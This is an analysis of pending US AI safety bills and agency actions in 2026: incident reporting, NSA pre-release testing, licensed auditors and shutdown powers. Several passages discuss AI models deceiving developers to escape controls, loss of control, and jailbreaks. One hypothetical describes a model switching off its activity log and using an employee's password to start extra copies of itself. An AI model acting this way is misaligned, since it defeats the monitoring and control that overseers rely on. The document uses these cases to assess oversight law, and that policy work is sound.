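California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will give them 72 hours. As in Moran's bill, the New York reports will be exempt from public-records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Illinois will also have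 a 72-hour deadline from the start of 2027.

Moran's bill allows seven days to report an incident, compared with three in New York, but it would probably produce far more reports. Sidhu and colleagues explain that New York adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers stolen model weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is hurt. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

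Fischer and Presta found that no AI breakout had clearly met the states' definition by the end of November 2026. According to GovAI, California officials said even the July attack on Hugging Face fell below their threshold. A short deadline does not help if companies never have to report, so Congress would do better to copy New York's 72-hour deadline and keep Moran's wider list of triggers.

H.R. 9477 would leave the state reporting laws in place, so a developer might have to report the same event several times. The FRONTIER Act, which has its own reporting rules, would displace all three state laws, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

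### Support and prospects

Two advocacy groups, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network, endorsed the bill in Moran's press release. Mark Beall, the network's president, said it would give the government "a reliable window" into dangerous capabilities "without dictating how companies innovate". That description is fair and probably helps with Republicans who dislike regulation. Moran also co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, so he does not seem opposed to stronger powers in principle.

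Incident reporting also appeals to people who doubt the more alarming accounts of AI. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blamed the recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic on badly built test environments rather than on models outwitting the people overseeing them, but still thought Congress could plausibly set up a reporting system.

In July, LegiScan listed Moran as the bill's only sponsor and showed no amendments and no action since its referral to committee. Congress had not enacted the bill by the end of November, with only weeks left in the term.

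## Giving the NSA access to models before release

H.R. 9477 relies on developers to report what they find in their own models. Section 3 of Senator Warner's S. 5061 would require companies to give the NSA access to frontier models at least 21 days before release, so the agency could examine them itself. The NSA could not block a release, even if the model turned out to be dangerous. Section 6 covers how the government handles flaws in AI systems, and section 7 would have the NSA share intelligence with AI companies.

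### Who decides which models are dangerous

The bill covers any model, or combination of models, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. It also covers a model that "could be modified" to do so. It has no computing threshold.

A new AI Risk Board would work out what that means in practice. The Commerce Secretary would have 90 days to create the board within NIST. NIST, the Commerce Department, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury would each choose at least one member, and the Secretary would add outside experts, including some who work for AI developers. Members would need Top Secret clearances and would have to disclose their financial ties. They could not take part in votes that would directly and materially benefit them or their employers, but that rule might not stop a developer's employee from voting for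 a general test that suits the employer's models.

The board would develop a process for technical evaluations to determine which capabilities, alone or in combination, are dangerous enough for a model to be covered. For example, it might include models that can break into power grid software unaided but leave out models that only explain known flaws. It would review these decisions periodically so that the law could cover smaller models as they gain dangerous abilities. The board would also make nonbinding recommendations on security measures, ways to assess the risk from a developer's own employees, and how much developers should spend on safety research.

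The bill does not make clear who decides whether a model is covered. The company would presumably decide first and NIST would check, since NIST would hear companies' objections to registering their models and report violations to the Attorney General. The duty to give the NSA access also has no start date, so read literally, it would apply before the board existed. The board must meet within 120 days of enactment but has no deadline for its evaluations.

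The phrase "could be modified" adds to this uncertainty, because a skilled team could retrain many ordinary models to help with hacking. Depending on how cautious they are, companies might send the NSA anything from only their best model to nearly every model they make.

### What a company would hand over

The company would have to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to the model, including its weights and the files and software needed to run it. S. 5061 would not require the company to provide training data, which the Energy Department could demand under S. 2938.

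It is unclear whether "access" means giving the NSA a copy of the model. King & Spalding advised developers to prepare for the "secure transfer of sensitive model assets". But a company could argue that letting NSA staff examine the weights in its own data center would satisfy the bill.

The duty applies only to models that a company introduces into commerce, so a developer could use a dangerous model in its own research for months without telling the NSA. The bill also doesn't specify whether an updated version of a model needs another 21 days. Requiring this for every update would cause constant delays because companies revise their models often, but exempting updates would let a company submit a weak version and upgrade it after release.

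Companies would also have to add each frontier model to a NIST registry before release and could attest there that they had submitted it to the NSA's test-bed. The registry would show officials which frontier models were on the market and who was responsible for them, which they would need to know in an emergency. But the bill sets no fine for failing to register.

### A test-bed for infrastructure operators

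The NSA would run a secure test-bed where infrastructure operators, and the companies that make or maintain their software, could test how a new model affects their systems. For example, a water utility's software supplier could have the model attack a copy of its control system, then fix the flaws the model exploited before criminals could buy access to it. This may be the bill's most useful provision, because it would help defenders even if the developer made no changes to the model.

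This test-bed would not depend on developers' consent, unlike the one in the Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027. Some developers might object to who else could use it, because several large companies that supply software to hospitals and utilities also develop AI. The bill would limit what researchers could publish, to protect companies' proprietary information, but it does not bar a developer's competitors from using the test-bed.

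The bill also does not explicitly require the NSA to test every model it receives. It requires companies to provide access and the NSA to make the test-bed available, although Warner's office described the program as a "mandatory secure testing environment". If no utility or researcher signed up to study a model, and the NSA's own staff were busy, the 21 days could pass with very little testing.

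### When testing finds a serious danger

Suppose a developer gives the NSA access to a model on June 1 and plans to release it on June 22. On June 12, a software supplier tries the model in the test-bed, and within an hour the model takes control of a simulated water treatment plant.

The NSA's director must "share relevant guidance" to inform "voluntary vendor actions". The agency might suggest a filter that blocks requests to attack industrial systems, or a delay while utilities install a patch. The developer could follow all or some of the advice, or release the model on June 22 as planned without a fine.

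The guidance might also come too late. King & Spalding noted that the bill does not specify what happens if testing is unfinished after 21 days or provide a way to resolve disagreements over the results. A developer that disagreed with the NSA could ignore its guidance, so the lack of a dispute process would matter mainly if officials used the results under another law.

Officials could probably use the NSA's test results to restrict a model, because S. 5061 does not limit the use of those results the way H.R. 9477 limits the use of incident reports. The Commerce Department could read the NSA's findings and then restrict the model through export controls, which it used on one company's models in June 2026. The bill would not authorize that step, but it would give officials better evidence for it.

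The guidance would also leave out some important dangers. The bill lists threats to the model itself and foreign actors using it to hack infrastructure, design weapons or conduct surveillance. It does not mention misuse by domestic criminals or loss of control. A tester who caught the model deceiving its operators could presumably tell the developer, but the bill does not direct the NSA to look for such behavior or advise on it.

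### When a developer skips the process

If a company released a harmless frontier model without giving the NSA access, and NIST's director determined that it had broken the rule, NIST would notify the Attorney General. The Attorney General would have to give the company seven days to comply before taking enforcement action. To comply, the company would have to show that it had both withdrawn the model and given the NSA access.

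The harmless model would therefore come off the market, while the model that took over the simulated water plant could stay on sale. This is odd, but the provision, like S. 2938, penalizes the company for breaking a procedure and not for selling a dangerous model. That makes it a release condition rather than a shutdown power. Withdrawal returns the model to its unreleased state so that the NSA can examine it, as should have happened before release.

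The bill does not say when the model could return. The most natural reading is that it could return 21 days after the NSA gets access, because a relaunch would introduce the model into commerce again.

The seven-day period also creates a loophole. A company could launch without telling the NSA, gain customers and publicity until the Attorney General's notice arrived, and then withdraw the model without paying anything. Nothing in the bill stops it from doing the same with its next model.

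### A fine tied to "voluntary" guidance

The clause that sets the fine is hard to follow. A company that breaks the access rule would owe at least $100,000 for each day its model was available "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance" from the NSA. The company would not have to follow the guidance, but the fines would continue until it obtained the guidance, which only the NSA can issue.

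The fine applies only to companies that break the access rule, so a company that gave access on time would owe nothing even if the guidance never arrived. If a company gave the NSA access late, say ten days before release, and refused to withdraw the model afterward, its fines would run until the NSA sent guidance. The agency has no deadline for sending it, so it could pressure the company by delaying. Once the guidance arrived, the fines would stop even if the company ignored all of it.

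This is probably careless drafting. The fines seem to have been meant to run until the NSA had examined the model, with the guidance serving as proof that it had. Congress could fix this by ending the fines 21 days after the company provided access, so that the NSA would no longer control when they end.

The minimum fine of $100,000 a day is small for the largest companies. A leading developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so the fine would be about 0.07% of its revenue. If launching three weeks early raised its revenue by 1% during those weeks, it would take in an extra $29 million and owe $2.1 million in minimum fines.

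A startup with $10 million in annual revenue takes in about $27,000 a day, so the same fine would be nearly four times its daily revenue. Courts could impose more than the minimum on a large company, but the bill gives no criteria for doing so. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would be fairer and would deter large developers better. They might comply anyway to protect their reputations and government contracts, but then the fine would be only a small part of the reason.

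### Model weights at an intelligence agency

A frontier model could help the NSA both protect American networks and spy on foreign ones. S. 5061 does not limit the agency's use of the weights to testing or require it to delete them afterward. If the NSA found a way to manipulate a model that foreign governments use, it might prefer to keep the method for spying rather than tell the developer, and the bill requires it to share only "relevant" guidance.

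Section 6 touches on this conflict. The government has a Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies decide whether to tell a vendor about a software flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work. The section would give the agencies 90 days to evaluate whether the process can handle flaws in AI systems and report to eight congressional committees. If the process could not, and the flaws deserved such a review, the agencies would have to create a suitable one within another 30 days.

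The Director of National Intelligence would also report on whether AI has changed the case for disclosing software flaws to vendors. If a rival's AI is likely to find a secret flaw within weeks, the flaw is less valuable to American spies and more dangerous to leave unpatched. Section 6 might therefore lead the government to tell vendors more, but it does not require the government to disclose any particular flaw.

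Theft is another concern, because the NSA could end up with the weights of every new American frontier model. The agency is probably better at guarding secrets than most AI companies, but in 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published some of its hacking tools, and attackers used one of them to spread the WannaCry ransomware. The bill sets no security standard for stored weights. Its public-records exemptions cover incident reports and shared threat information but not models submitted for testing, though existing exemptions for trade secrets and classified information would probably protect those.

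Testing models on the developer's own computers would reduce both problems but would make the test-bed harder to run, because dozens of utilities might need to connect to a company's servers. A simpler improvement would be to ban using the weights for anything but testing and set a deadline for deleting them.

### Whether 21 days is enough

The NSA could probably run a standard set of hacking tests in three weeks. It would have much more trouble arranging for utilities to try the model on their own systems, studying the results and writing useful advice in that time. If the advice arrived on the 20th day, the developer would have one day to act on it before the planned release. The June 2026 executive order lets companies volunteer their models up to 30 days before release, which is better but still tight.

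Developers would see 21 days as a long time when a competitor is about to launch. The release delay might be much shorter, because a company could give the NSA access while it finished its own tests and prepared its marketing. A better law might start with 21 days and let the NSA ask for a short extension when it found something serious, although an extension that depended on the test results would amount to a limited shutdown power.

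### Open-weight models

This system suits open-weight models poorly because anyone can download their weights. If the NSA's advice arrived a week late, the developer could publish a safer version but could not make anyone switch to it. The 21 days before release therefore matter most for these models.

The penalties also make little sense for models with published weights. A developer that published weights without giving the NSA access could not truthfully say that it had withdrawn the model, so it might be unable to comply within seven days. But the fine covers only days when a model "controlled by that person" is available, and the developer could argue that it no longer controlled copies on other people's computers. A court could find that the violation was impossible to cure, or that the fines had stopped almost at once.

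Early access to foreign models would be harder still to get, because a Chinese laboratory would be very unlikely to show the NSA its weights three weeks before release. The bill does not define "provider", so an American cloud company that offered customers the Chinese model might have to submit it instead. The weights would already be public by then, so submitting them would be easy but would not give the NSA an early look.

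### Sharing intelligence with developers

Section 7 would give the NSA 180 days to set up a pilot program for warning AI companies about foreign threats, much like the one in the Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027. This one would admit American companies that provide AI services to any federal agency, not just the Defense Department or an intelligence agency. The warnings could cover hackers inside a company's network, corrupted training data and attempts to copy a model through distillation.

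The NSA could not choose companies in a way that gave one a competitive advantage, or exclude a company for its political views. Companies would be protected from lawsuits for sharing information under the program. Participants could use the intelligence only to protect the supply chains of AI models that the government buys. Read strictly, this limit would bar a company from using a warning to protect a model it sells only to consumers, although the same security measures would often protect both kinds of model.

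CISA would separately bring together companies and others to develop voluntary practices for protecting the AI supply chain. Like the pilot, this effort addresses threats from foreign adversaries rather than from a model that misbehaves on its own.

### Warner's case for the bill

In prepared remarks quoted in Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, Warner said that the worst national security failures often come when officials recognize a threat but do not act until after a crisis. He also said that "we're not putting this genie back in the bottle", and he opposes moratoriums on data centers. A bill that makes companies show their models to the government but lets them keep selling those models fits both views well.

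Warner also wants more predictable rules. In an August 2026 letter released by his office, he and four other Democratic senators warned that sudden, unexplained restrictions on American models could drive customers to Chinese ones. They noted that a Chinese laboratory's stock price had roughly doubled after the Commerce Department's action in June. The senators called for a "statutory framework" and asked the administration how a company could present technical evidence or appeal a restriction.

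S. 5061 would supply only part of that framework. Companies would know when to submit a model and to whom, but the bill has no appeals process for restrictions and does not change the Commerce Department's export control powers. A company could comply with the bill and still suddenly lose access to its market. Warner's argument for acting early is stronger, because the NSA and infrastructure operators could learn about a dangerous capability before attackers had it, but it does not justify leaving the developer free to ignore what they learn.

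### The bill's status

In September, while S. 5061 waited in the Senate Commerce Committee, some senators were considering a stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the negotiators' draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

On September 24, Warner and Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would require companies to test new models for safety and security before release. Warner planned to ask the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent but told reporters that it "probably won't happen" (Belmore 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*).

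Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee holding S. 5061, objected on September 29 (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). The same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson joined President Trump and AI executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

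## The FRONTIER Act's safety plans, incident reports and outside auditors

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would leave most of the checking of frontier models to their developers and private auditors, while Warner's bill would have government testers examine them. Developers would report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Larger developers would also write safety plans, and the largest would hire licensed auditors to judge whether those plans were good enough. In return, states would lose much of their power to write similar rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026.

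Most of the bill deals with planning, reporting and auditing, but section 8 would create a shutdown power by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Which developers it covers

Like S. 2938, the bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, and developers in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below them.

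| Tier | Financial test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an annual auditor; register with Commerce; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire an independent verification organization |

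A company falls into the upper tiers only if it has both enough revenue and enough spending. A laboratory that had raised $10 billion from investors and had no revenue would have to report incidents but would not need a safety plan or an auditor, even if its models were the most capable in the world.

The bill would let Commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them. It would require Commerce to set them so that they cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in efficiency. Those advances let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

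### A safety plan the developer has to follow

Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they test for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights, and decide whether to release a model or use it internally.

The bill's only requirement for emergency planning is that the developer describe how it handles "identifying and responding to a critical safety incident". The plan would not have to name who can switch a model off, set a time limit for doing so, or provide for rehearsals. The Commerce Department could add such details in the minimum requirements for plans, which it would have 180 days to issue.

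The developer would have to comply with the plan it published. This is one of the bill's better ideas because it turns voluntary promises into legal duties, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague. The company could revise its plan as long as the new version met the minimum requirements and it published a justification within 30 days of any major change.

Each year an outside auditor would check whether the company had followed its plan. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the company, and the company could not tie payment to the result.

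### Critical safety incidents

The bill defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or unauthorized copying or modification of them
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it

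The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

The FRONTIER Act would count stolen model weights and loss of control as incidents even if nobody got hurt, so it would cover incidents that the California and New York laws miss. It does not define "loss of control". A model that broke out of its test environment would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether a coding agent that ran for another minute after an order to stop would. The bill also leaves out near-misses, failed thefts and newly discovered capabilities, all of which H.R. 9477 would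 cover.

A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The report to Commerce would need only the date, the reason the event qualified and whether it involved internal use, plus anything Commerce required by regulation.

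Members of the public, including outside researchers and worried employees, could report incidents confidentially through the same channel. Warner's voluntary database is not clearly open to either group. Commerce would have to review every report from a developer, but not those from the public.

The FRONTIER Act would give developers less protection than H.R. 9477. It limits which officials can see incident reports, but it does not expressly exempt the reports from public-records laws or bar their use in lawsuits. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the reports. Regulators and injured people could learn more as a result, but developers would probably write less candid reports.

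### An under secretary with no budget

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive the reports and license the auditors. The bill creates this office in a single line of its definitions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the president appoints Commerce's other under secretaries with Senate confirmation. The Commerce Secretary alone would appoint this one.

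The bill authorizes no money for the office and gives it no special power to hire technical experts. The office could charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them. It would still have to issue three sets of regulations and open the reporting channels within 180 days. The Secretary could perhaps lend it staff from CAISI, but the bill never mentions CAISI, which is itself short of people and money. Without a budget, the office would probably miss its deadlines, and incident reports could go unread.

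### Independent verification organizations

An independent verification organization is a private, government-licensed auditor that checks a developer's safety practices. The annual auditor would check whether a company had followed its plan, while the verification organization would judge whether the plan and the company's safeguards were adequate. It could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would report to the company and the under secretary at least every six months.

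Safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. An auditor might have to make very hard judgments, such as weighing faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic. The bill does not explain how to do this, and each auditing organization would propose its own methods when it applied for a license. Developers would choose which organization to hire and could look for the most lenient one.

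Commerce could counter this by refusing a license to any applicant with weak methods or close ties to the industry. It would also have to revoke an auditor's license if a model the auditor had verified fell short, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. That rule would give auditors a good reason to document the problems they find.

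Injured people could sue an auditor only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct, so carelessness alone would not be enough. This immunity might attract auditors to a new and risky business, but it leaves the Commerce Department as almost the only check on their work.

The largest developers would not need a verification organization until a year after Commerce licensed the first one able to take on a client. If no suitable organization applied, the requirement would never take effect.

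### One incident under the bill

Suppose the bill has been law for two years, and a very large developer is using an unreleased model to run experiments on its own computers. Under its published plan, the developer must disconnect any model that gets around the company's monitoring and keep it offline until the head of safety approves its return.

At 9 a.m. on Monday, June 4, 2029, engineers discover that the model has switched off its activity log and used an employee's password to start extra copies of itself. This is probably a loss of control, so the company has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to report it to the under secretary.

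If managers leave the model running because an important project depends on it, the company violates its own plan and risks a fine of up to $1 million a day. The Attorney General can also ask a court to order the company to comply, which here would mean disconnecting the model. If the company had promised only to take "appropriate steps", the court would have much less to enforce.

The company does not have to notify its verification organization, but the under secretary can require a special assessment. On June 18 the organization concludes that its last favorable finding no longer holds, and it must send a supplemental report to the company and the under secretary by June 25. The company has until July 2 to describe its repairs, and the organization has until July 9 to give an opinion on them. The company must send its response and that opinion to the under secretary by July 16, six weeks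 after the discovery.

The company can meet every deadline in the auditing section even if the organization considers the repairs inadequate. The public may not learn of that judgment for months, because the company must publish a summary and redacted copy of each regular report but not of supplemental ones.

### What officials could order

Outside section 8, officials could enforce the bill's procedures but could not directly order a developer to make a model safer. The Attorney General, and state attorneys general who had signed up, could seek fines and injunctions over a missing plan, a late incident report or a refusal to admit the auditors. A developer would have to say what it had done or planned to do about an auditor's recommendations, but would not have to carry them out.

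Commerce's licensing rules would have to include "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". This ambiguous passage more likely concerns auditors' failings than developers', because only auditors would have licenses to lose. But the under secretary might claim that it allows rules forcing developers to make repairs.

Large developers would also need a current registration to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. This release condition is weak because the fine is only $10,000 a day. The registration would still be useful in an emergency because it must list three people officials can contact.

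Section 8 is much stronger and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike the private auditors, the Secretary would not have to weigh the model's benefits. An order could also be partial, such as allowing a company to run a model only with certain safeguards, so in an emergency the Secretary could in effect demand changes.

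The Secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, before completing that finding. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and rule. If both used all their time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed.

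A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The developer could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, but the order would stay in force unless the court ruled otherwise. Before a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

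Such an order would require officials to show a present or impending risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Even then, the Secretary would not have to act. In the example, a model making copies of itself on company computers would not justify an order without evidence of such a risk. A verification organization that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary, but only the very largest developers would have one.

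Section 8 would also bar any other official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could not use export controls for that purpose, though it could still use them for other reasons, such as keeping technology from a foreign military. The AI Kill Switch Act, made public the same day, would instead give the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to order a shutdown.

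### What changed from the June draft

The bill grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

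| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier | Revenue above $50 million a year | No revenue test |
| Who needs a licensed auditor | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Very large developers only |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Office in charge | CAISI, with $100 million a year authorized for three years | A new under secretary, with no money authorized |
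| Emergency orders | None | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating AI model development | Rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| Expiry | Three years for the main federal duties and preemption | None |

The draft counted any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures as a critical safety incident. That might have included every successful jailbreak, so the sponsors were probably right to drop that provision. They also removed a requirement that safety plans cover the risks of internal use, such as a model getting around oversight. Large developers would instead send the Commerce Department a summary of those risks, usually every three months.

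Dropping the whistleblower protections is harder to defend. The June draft protected current and former employees and contractors who reported what they reasonably believed was a violation of federal AI law. Someone fired for reporting could have complained to the Labor Department and, if it had not decided within 180 days, gone to court. Those who won would have got their jobs back with double back pay, and companies could not have used contracts to waive these rights.

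Under the FRONTIER Act, an engineer could tell Commerce that a company was hiding a loss of control, but the bill would not stop the company from firing the engineer. This undermines the public reporting channel, since employees are the most likely to know about an incident inside a laboratory. California's protections for AI whistleblowers would probably survive, because the bill's preemption clause concerns disclosures by developers. Employees in many other states would have less protection.

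### Preemption as the price

The bill offers preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, to companies and to lawmakers who dislike state AI rules. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. They could still apply general laws, protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

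The case for this trade is fairly strong. A developer sells the same model in every state, and after an incident its engineers should not have to work out which of several definitions and deadlines apply. Obernolte argued that the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The bill is also stronger in several ways than the state laws it would replace, because it covers thefts and losses of control that hurt nobody and allows emergency orders. State attorneys general could help enforce it. Without preemption, the bill would probably lose much of its Republican support.

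Opponents can reply that states have passed AI safety laws while Congress has mostly held hearings. If the federal rules proved weak, states could not fill the gaps, and Congress might take years to act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the June draft. The new preemption clause is permanent, though narrower than the one in that draft.

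Opponents could draw two more arguments from the text. Preemption would begin as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish their safety plans, and Commerce would have six months to set up incident reporting. Until those federal requirements started, states might be unable to enforce their own. Preemption would also protect every AI developer, including those below the federal threshold. If a small company built a model specialized in designing viruses, the FRONTIER Act would not require it to report a dangerous incident, and states could not require it to do so.

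Congress could meet both objections by delaying preemption until the federal duties took effect and limiting it to developers subject to those duties. It should also clarify the word "new", because California could argue that SB 53's obligations predate the bill and so are not new, which would defeat much of the clause's purpose.

States also have tools besides AI safety laws. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Florida was trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If Florida is relying on general consumer protection law, the FRONTIER Act might well not affect its case.

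### The bill in committee

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed that the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced, and listed no committee vote as of early September.

Saxena reported that month that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer and that none had reached the House floor. Saxena also described a measure with transparency, incident-reporting and outside-audit requirements, which sounds like the FRONTIER Act, but it is unclear whether the act was one of the eleven. It was not among the bills the Science Committee approved on June 25, because Obernolte and Trahan had not yet introduced it.

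The House then went home early for the November election (McDaniel, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*). Everett and Gold (2026) reported on September 29 in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Senate negotiators might not even introduce their own bill before the election.

Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December 2026. If it does not pass the bill before the term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, which would at least let them restore the whistleblower protections and add a budget.

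## What agencies have done without a new statute

By December 2026, federal agencies had used their existing authority to write an incident playbook, set up voluntary testing of new models and publish guidance on AI agents that break their operators' rules. The Commerce Department had also forced a company to withdraw two frontier models, which most of the pending bills would not authorize any official to do.

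### CISA's exercise and playbook

CISA held its first exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, working through a simulated cyberattack on an AI-enabled system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. They examined how companies would respond and what information companies and the government would need to share with each other. In a second exercise, CISA tested a draft playbook with AI companies and infrastructure operators that were adopting AI, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* page.

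CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025, five months before Representative LaHood introduced his bill for an NSA playbook. The NSA's would mainly help developers prevent theft, while CISA's covers what companies should voluntarily tell the agency about an attack on an AI system and what the agency may do with that information.

CISA's definition of an incident limits the playbook's use. An event counts if it threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, another system that depends on it, or the information they store. Stolen model weights and corrupted training data clearly qualify. The definition works less well when the AI system itself causes the harm. If an agent with a valid password sends a customer's money to the wrong account, a company could reasonably conclude that the playbook does not apply because nobody has attacked anything.

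### The AI Action Plan's unfinished work

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for more federal capacity to respond to AI incidents. It assigned NIST, including CAISI, to work with industry to add AI to the standards, response frameworks and equipment that incident response teams use. It also called for CISA to add AI to the playbooks that federal agencies follow after a cyberattack. It is unclear whether CISA has finished that revision.

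NIST moved slowly, holding a workshop on AI incidents ten months after the plan came out. More than 400 people participated. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), the slides for the workshop, divided AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction. The second group fills the gap in CISA's definition. But NIST had only planned its work on each group, and Raunak and Cihon still asked whether existing guidance was sufficient.

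NIST published a report on the workshop in November 2026. The bulletin announcing it, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), listed an update to the agency's main incident response guide as future work. That update could take a while, given that the guide's last two revisions came out in 2012 and 2025 (Nelson, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

NIST has partly carried out its assignment. Sixteen months after the plan, it had gathered advice and helped write one useful set of practices for developers, but response teams in hospitals and power companies were still using a guide that NIST had not updated for AI.

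### Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, calls for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before launch. Unlike Senator Warner's S. 5061, the order imposes no fine on developers that refuse.

Developers have some reason to take part in government testing. The testers may know about foreign hacking methods that a company has never seen, and officials who have already examined a model are less likely to react with alarm after its release.

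Outsiders have had trouble finding out how the framework works. In an August letter released by Senator Warner's office, five senators asked which agencies would evaluate models, what standards they would apply and whether independent experts could help design the tests. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still withholding such details in early November. Some secrecy about the tests themselves makes sense, because a developer could train a model to pass a test it had seen, but that does not explain withholding who makes the decisions.

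### The order to withdraw two models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department relied on export controls, which let it require a license before a company sends sensitive software or technology abroad. Sharing technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, so the directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

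The Commerce Department's controls took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Commerce and Anthropic then negotiated in private for 18 days. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of trusted partners on June 26, the department lifted the controls on June 30, and both models were available again on July 1.

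The department cited a national security concern when it acted but did not disclose its evidence. According to the senators, the concern later turned out to be a narrow finding about a jailbreak. Skilled users can jailbreak most models, so the public could not tell why this case was serious enough to withdraw two models. The senators asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a flaw that a company can fix or a capability too dangerous to release.

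The legal basis is also debatable. The senators described it as "an infrequently used authority" and asked which laws the administration would use for future restrictions. Anthropic could have argued that it had not exported the model, because a foreign customer who types in a question receives only an answer. It would have been hard to make that argument in court quickly, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export control decisions from much of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, and most lawsuits last far longer than 18 days.

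In practice the directive shut the models down, but only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A developer that verified nationality could have kept selling to Americans, including criminals, and its American staff could have kept using the models internally. Export controls are therefore a poor tool against loss of control, because that danger does not depend on the user's nationality.

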